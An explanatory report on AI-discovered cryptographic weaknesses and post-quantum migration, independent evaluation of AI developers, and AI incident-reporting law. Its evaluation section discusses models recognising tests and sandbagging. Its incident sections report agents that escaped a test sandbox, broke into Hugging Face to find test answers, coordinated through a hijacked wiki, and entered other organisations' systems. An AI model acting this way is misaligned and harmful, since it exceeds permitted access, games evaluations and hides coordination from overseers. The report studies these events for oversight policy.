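On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices in these schemes have hundreds of dimensions. Breaking a scheme amounts to finding a grid point close to a given position. Both standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys small. Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

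The result concerns how fast the number of steps in an attack grows with n, the size of the lattice's building blocks. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the first number from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸, but the second only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. Against the second kind of attack, larger blocks add much less security than designers had expected.

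These simple formulas leave out the new algorithm's enormous overheads. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers examined the papers and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

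The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations that already use the new standards to change nothing, since a mistake in a hurried change is a greater risk than the attack. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

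### The weaknesses nobody has published

A more urgent finding is still secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The NSA still told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and eight technology companies backed the government's guidance. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report that Tsai quotes.

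Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

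*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have said about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common such curves, was broken, though cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the design strength. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. None of this is confirmed, but it fits the companies' statement, which rules out the new standards as the target and so points towards the old ones.

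The secrecy makes the discovery harder for attackers to copy, but it also means a hospital with a limited budget can't tell whether to replace its RSA or its elliptic-curve equipment first. Soghoian fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but rushed, without the years of planning and testing.

The NSA may extend the secrecy to future work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research themselves. His objection is strong if foreign models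 are only months behind, because a pause would then give defenders little extra time and would stop the people most likely to warn them of the next flaw.

### Mosca's rule

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is moving early enough:

x + y < z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration will take, and z is the time until someone can break the current method. If x + y is larger than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

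Suppose a hospital sends test results to specialists over the internet. A 30-year-old patient's results should stay private for about 50 years. NIST estimates that deployed technology as a whole could take 10 to 20 years to adopt the new algorithms, so assume the hospital needs 10. If the current encryption is broken in 15 years, a result sent under it at the end of the migration, in year 10, would be protected for only 5 of the 50 years it should stay private.

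The hospital can't fix this by working faster, since the 50 years its records must stay secret already exceed the 15 years before the encryption breaks. Results it sent yesterday will become readable if somebody recorded them. But each year it cuts from the migration protects another year of results, so it should start with the connections that carry medical records. A payment card number that expires in three years passes the test, because 3 + 10 is less than 15.

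A login needs almost no lasting secrecy, so it also passes, needing 10 years when a break is assumed to be 15 years away. It would fail if the break came in five years. A mathematical discovery that works on ordinary computers could arrive without warning, whereas planners used to assume they would get some warning by watching companies build larger quantum computers. Replacing signatures is therefore more urgent than it looked a year ago.

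### Migration step by step

An organisation first needs an inventory of where it uses cryptography, including in equipment and software bought from suppliers. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites an audit published in October which found that none of 24 large American agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. Some lacked complete inventories, and others lacked experts, funding processes or plans for testing.

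The next step is usually a hybrid scheme, which uses an old and a new method together. For key exchange, the two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, then hash the two shared secrets into one key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to get the key. A hybrid signature consists of two signatures, and the software must reject it unless both are valid. If one valid signature is enough, a forger needs to break only the weaker scheme.

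Then the organisation replaces certificates and devices. Certificate authorities need new keys, browsers and operating systems have to accept those keys, and every server needs a new certificate. The manufacturer of a device such as a hospital scanner can send it a new public key in an update signed with the old scheme, but only while that scheme is secure. After a break, the scanner can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from a forged one. If the old key is permanently fixed in a chip, someone has to replace the chip or the whole scanner.

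Last, the organisation turns off the old methods. New certificates give a bank little protection against forgery while its customers' browsers still accept the old kind, because a criminal can forge one of the old kind in the bank's name.

NIST set dates for this last step in its final transition report, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). It will discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the 2030 date applies to every key size. The most sensitive federal systems must switch key exchange by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Australia aims to finish its whole transition by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Five weeks after NIST published its timetable on 27 October, it said it would soon issue a faster one, according to Soghoian.

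### Why signatures move more slowly

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. The ML-DSA sizes below come from slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

When a browser connects to a website, it often receives five signatures and two public keys, since it has to check the chain of certificates as well as the site itself. These take 448 bytes with elliptic curves and 14,724 with ML-DSA-44, about 33 times as much. The increase will hardly affect a laptop on a fast connection, but it may be too much for a sensor that sends short messages over a slow radio link. ML-KEM in its usual version adds only about 2,300 bytes, once per connection.

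Upgrading key exchange also requires fewer people to cooperate. If a browser maker and a large web host both add ML-KEM, every connection between them is protected from that day against being recorded and decrypted later. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, announced in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. Ryan wrote in December 2026 that most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM, as did the messaging services Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA was much rarer, although some organisations had begun to sign software and certificates with it. Cloudflare's figure is also weak evidence about hospitals and factories, whose equipment doesn't update itself the way a browser does.

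### Being able to change again

The new methods may fail too, as HAWK did. Cryptographic agility means designing a system so that its owner can replace one method without rebuilding the rest. An agile scanner, for instance, would have spare memory for larger keys and keep its cryptography in a separate component that the manufacturer can update. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the December warnings have made agility a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

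Agility helps only if there is another method to switch to. CIRG therefore recommends that NIST standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. SLH-DSA is one alternative for signatures, since it depends only on hash functions. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, a key-exchange method based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

Suppose two methods each have a 5% chance of breaking within ten years. If the breaks are independent, a hybrid of the two has a 0.25% chance of failing. But if one break makes the other 50% likely, perhaps because the same AI model is good at both kinds of mathematics, the chance is 2.5%. And if the rumours about elliptic curves are right, the security of the usual hybrid of elliptic curves and ML-KEM would depend entirely on ML-KEM's lattice mathematics.

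Every extra cryptographic method adds code and more places for the kind of programming mistake that AI now finds quickly. Supporting many methods also lets an attacker try to trick two computers into choosing the weakest. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, avoids this by using one fixed set of methods, which its developers would replace in a new version if one of them broke. That is simpler and probably safer for software that everyone can update within days. It works much less well for a hospital scanner that stays in service for 20 years, because the hospital would have to keep the old version running until every machine that connects to the scanner could change at the same time.

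## Independent evaluation of AI systems and their developers

In an independent evaluation, a body outside the developer tests or audits an AI system or the company that made it. This is the usual way to check claims that a customer such as a hospital can't verify itself, for example that a model will refuse to help criminals, or that the developer would notice if its own agents misbehaved. A hospital can verify the signature on a software update with a public key, but checking these claims takes access that only the developer can give, and the developer has an interest in the result.

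### Models, companies and deployments

Suppose the hospital uses an AI model to sort referral letters by urgency. An evaluator can test the model by giving it difficult letters, or by trying to make it write malicious code. An auditor can visit the developer and compare a list of all the agents the company runs with those its monitoring software covers. An inspector can visit the hospital to see which patient files the model can open and whether any urgent patients waited too long. A good result from one check is weak evidence about the other two. For example, the model could pass every test and still delay treatment because somebody connected it to the wrong waiting list.

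Most outside evaluation so far has been model testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it had conducted audits. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late: some of the worst harm could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release; many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model; and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

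METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a broader approach, assessing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

### From scope to publication

The evaluator and the company first agree on what to examine. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that the company state specific safety claims for the evaluator to confirm or refute. "Our models are safe" is too vague to refute, but "no model has tried to get round our controls during internal use" is specific enough, as long as the evaluator can search the records.

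The agreed scope determines what access the evaluator needs. Anyone can question a model through its public interface, but its safeguards may hide what it could do without them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says some testers of GPT-5 therefore received early versions both with and without safeguards. Others could read the chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. Access to the model's internal calculations lets researchers look for signs that it has recognised that it is being tested. Evaluators who audit the company also need internal documents and conversations with staff.

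Outsiders can review a company's methods when repeating its work would cost too much. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a criminal might achieve. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

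The evaluator then writes a report, and the company checks the draft for errors and confidential information. Depending on the contract, the company can use this review to protect a trade secret or suppress a bad result. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

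When an outside evaluation finds a problem, the developer usually decides what to do about it. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, expected Anthropic to revise it, and published the original review alongside an updated one. METR also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents, and OpenAI expanded the monitoring. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Regulators and other companies can now read about that disagreement, though METR can't make Anthropic act on it.

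### What evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access employees have. Anthropic began with six METR staff, an arrangement it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company provides equipment and workspace and can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto a report.

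In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of them published their terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with those at Anthropic and in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

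| Arrangement | Access | What the company can withhold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Early versions of models, some without safeguards | Anything confidential, including outputs of unreleased models | Only with OpenAI's written approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Some sensitive information | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
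| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | One public report, with the full version going to a board committee |

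The newer terms are clearly better than the 2025 contracts. But Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can't publish its findings about that model, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

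*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each further request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

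An outside evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusions is less useful if the company redacts the evidence behind them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

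### What governments can demand

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with the developers. Their governments fund them, so they don't need the developers as customers. They can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But they still depend on the developers for early access to models.

The European Commission has legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines as large as those for breaking the Act's rules on marking AI content. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how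 far the Commission can examine models that a company uses only internally.

The United States has a voluntary scheme. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Missing the deadline carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

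Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that control standards are not due until January, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company could pick an undemanding auditor, or hire one of the evaluators it already works with, since the accord, as Anthropic describes it, accepts evaluators as well as auditors.

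### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Nobody has run an experiment on whether outside evaluation makes AI companies safer. The best causal evidence on outside checks comes from studies of factory pollution in India and workplace safety in California.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate readings.

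Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations in response. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system, rather than a few dishonest firms, had caused the false reports.

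The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but the changes complement each other. An auditor whom the factory neither chooses nor pays has no client to please, and repeated measurements make lying risky. If technicians repeat a random fifth of all readings, there is about an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of ten falsified readings.

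California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. The inspectors worked for the state and could fine employers.

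More inspections do not always help. In another Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled how often officials visited factories, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and officials found few of them on the extra visits.

### Which of these features AI evaluation has

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff. No company has its evaluators chosen at random. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, as auditors did under Gujarat's old system.

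Outside evaluators differ in whether they are paid. METR is funded by donations and, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money for its pilot either. OpenAI has offered payment to all its outside testers and says the payment never depends on the result.

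Accenture's position is weaker. The consulting firm became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, and Anthropic pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

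Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges points to METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies and the building it shares with some of them, all of which would concern an accountant. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses the ties itself, and its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that they haven't silenced it. The point about withdrawal is harder to answer. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had shut it out, but Anthropic may prefer that embarrassment to having something serious exposed.

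Repeat measurements would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Anyone can run another evaluator's tests on an open-weight model, and METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. With a closed model, the developer would have to give a second team the same access. To copy more of the system, the six companies in the White House accord could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign evaluators by lottery and pay others to repeat some of the tests. Few evaluators would be available for the lottery at first. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity, which could help if the new evaluators don't all depend on Anthropic for work.

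A more basic difference is that Gujarat's technicians had an instrument for measuring smoke, while nobody has one for measuring the chance that an AI system will escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. She wants companies to publish the evidence first so that other researchers can work out what it means. Her argument is strong for questions about a model's intentions but weaker for questions about procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. An auditor could answer that now by comparing a list of the agents with a list of those monitored, just as California's inspectors could see that a machine had no guard without a theory of accidents.

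### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests in which a model could sabotage its user's work, and it never does so. If the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it sabotages fewer than about 0.3% of real tasks. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so adding more tests of the same kind may not help.

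Evaluators can get around this problem by studying records of real use, because a model has less reason to treat ordinary work as a test. Apollo will look for attempts to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, and METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought for signs that it has noticed a test. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so Apollo will separately assess whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Evaluators have to work inside the company to study these records, because outsiders can't see them.

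### Short deadlines and misleading scores

Evaluators have also complained about a lack of time. In 2025 METR said it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before release and that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). The embedded projects last weeks or months, which allows more thorough work, but their results may come late. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models in November, sixteen weeks later. A company that wants to use the findings before it releases a model has to let evaluators start during training or delay the release until the findings are ready.

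Even a careful test of a model's abilities may not predict how useful or dangerous it is in people's hands. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 people in Britain were given a description of a medical case and had to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked. People often left out important details or overlooked the right answer among several suggestions. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without real users would miss this kind of failure in any model.

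Tests can also understate risk. A model that scores poorly in a short laboratory test might do much more harm if a patient criminal gave it better tools. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. For the hospital that sorts its referral letters with AI, the most useful test is probably local. Before the model affects anyone's treatment, doctors could sort a random sample of letters themselves and compare their choices with the model's, then repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model.

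## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

An evaluator can find faults only in the systems it examines, and only while it has access. Incident reporting can cover the rest by collecting accounts of what went wrong in everyday use or in a company's own tests. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, through failure or misuse. If an update makes a hospital's AI model put urgent referral letters last, every other hospital that uses the model could learn of the problem from a good report.

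For the warning to work, someone has to notice the misplaced letters, judge that they qualify as an incident and report them in time. An authority then has to investigate and publish what it learned, and the other hospitals have to change something in response.

### Where hospital reports get lost

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the American health department measured how often harm to patients was reported, investigated and followed by changes. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and identified 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed someone. Staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%. The hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after five, less than 2% of the 293.

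Most of the loss came at the second step. In about 62% of the cases, staff didn't think they should report the harm. In another 25%, they usually reported that kind of harm but hadn't this time. Medicare already required hospitals to track harm to patients, so a rule alone did not produce the reports. AI errors may be even easier to miss, since a patient whose letter the model misplaced just seems to have a late appointment.

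The last step can fail even when the earlier ones work. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the lesson to TWA. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

### Who must report, and how soon

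The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only Article 73. The American state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

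| Rule and start date | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (December 2027 for most systems) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | Set by each country |
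| EU code of practice (duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
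| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 73 was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. In both American states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must be reported to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Illinois will also require reports to a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027.

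The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's rule makes it harder for a company to delay a report by waiting to conclude that an incident occurred.

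No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents, and no binding international scheme exists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure as a discouraging precedent. Four years after Congress passed it, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois share one narrow definition of a reportable AI incident, with four categories. Three require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed, developers lose control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category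 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

In summer 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

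On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, whose staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, then announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

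That disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July 2026, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to CyberScoop, two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Meta disclosed similar break-ins, and the UK AI Security Institute reported harmful activity by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during its own tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*).

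In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, rather than anyone whose job was to watch the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

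### What the companies had to report

California did not require a report about the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could have applied. KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Their reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't settle whether a report was required. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task, and it was even harder to show that a break-in with limited damage had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

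They also point out that the definition requires a developer to report the details of an event only if it involved deception or an increased risk, but an official often needs those details to tell whether it did.

The EU rules cover more but also have gaps. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Next Web notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. It may not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied to it.

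Even so, OpenAI filed a report about the wiki with the Commission. A spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived or under which duty OpenAI had filed it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late. Both companies had also told the Commission about the earlier break-ins before the public knew, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. OpenAI said it had also been in touch with law enforcement.

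California's filings are harder to count. Its law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish anonymised totals only from January 2027, according to the text on Counsel Stack. At the August hearing, the chair of the assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Because the reporting threshold is so high, a lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that companies were ignoring the law.

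Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from Hugging Face, outside researchers or voluntary disclosure by developers. Voluntary disclosure puts more open companies at a disadvantage, because they attract scrutiny that silent competitors avoid. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had announced no such incidents. They may have had none, not looked for them or kept quiet. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no published information on how Google DeepMind would report serious incidents.

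### Who could investigate

California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack, and members of Congress asked the company for records, with little success. The most detailed outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI limited their researchers' access to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly, so they could describe the agents' actions much better than the managers'.

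The Commission doesn't depend on that kind of permission. It can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office. It also opened a whistleblower channel, which lets an engineer who disagrees with a decision like the one on 27 June go to the authority directly. The channel helps with incidents a company has noticed and dismissed, but not with those that nobody inside the company has noticed.

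### Lowering the threshold

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed wording, which covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the wiki incident, in which the agents took over somebody else's website without stealing anything.

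Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced hacking or biological abilities, or reveal a failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. In November, a state report also recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

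Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and SB 53 requires very little in each report. This weakens the usual objection that a lower threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, a problem PHP's security team already has with reports of software flaws. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice, followed by a full account for important cases. Officials could then set most notices aside and still have a record if the same thing happened elsewhere.

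### A prompt report that left out the worst part

A company can report an incident on time but leave out important facts. Since 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging.

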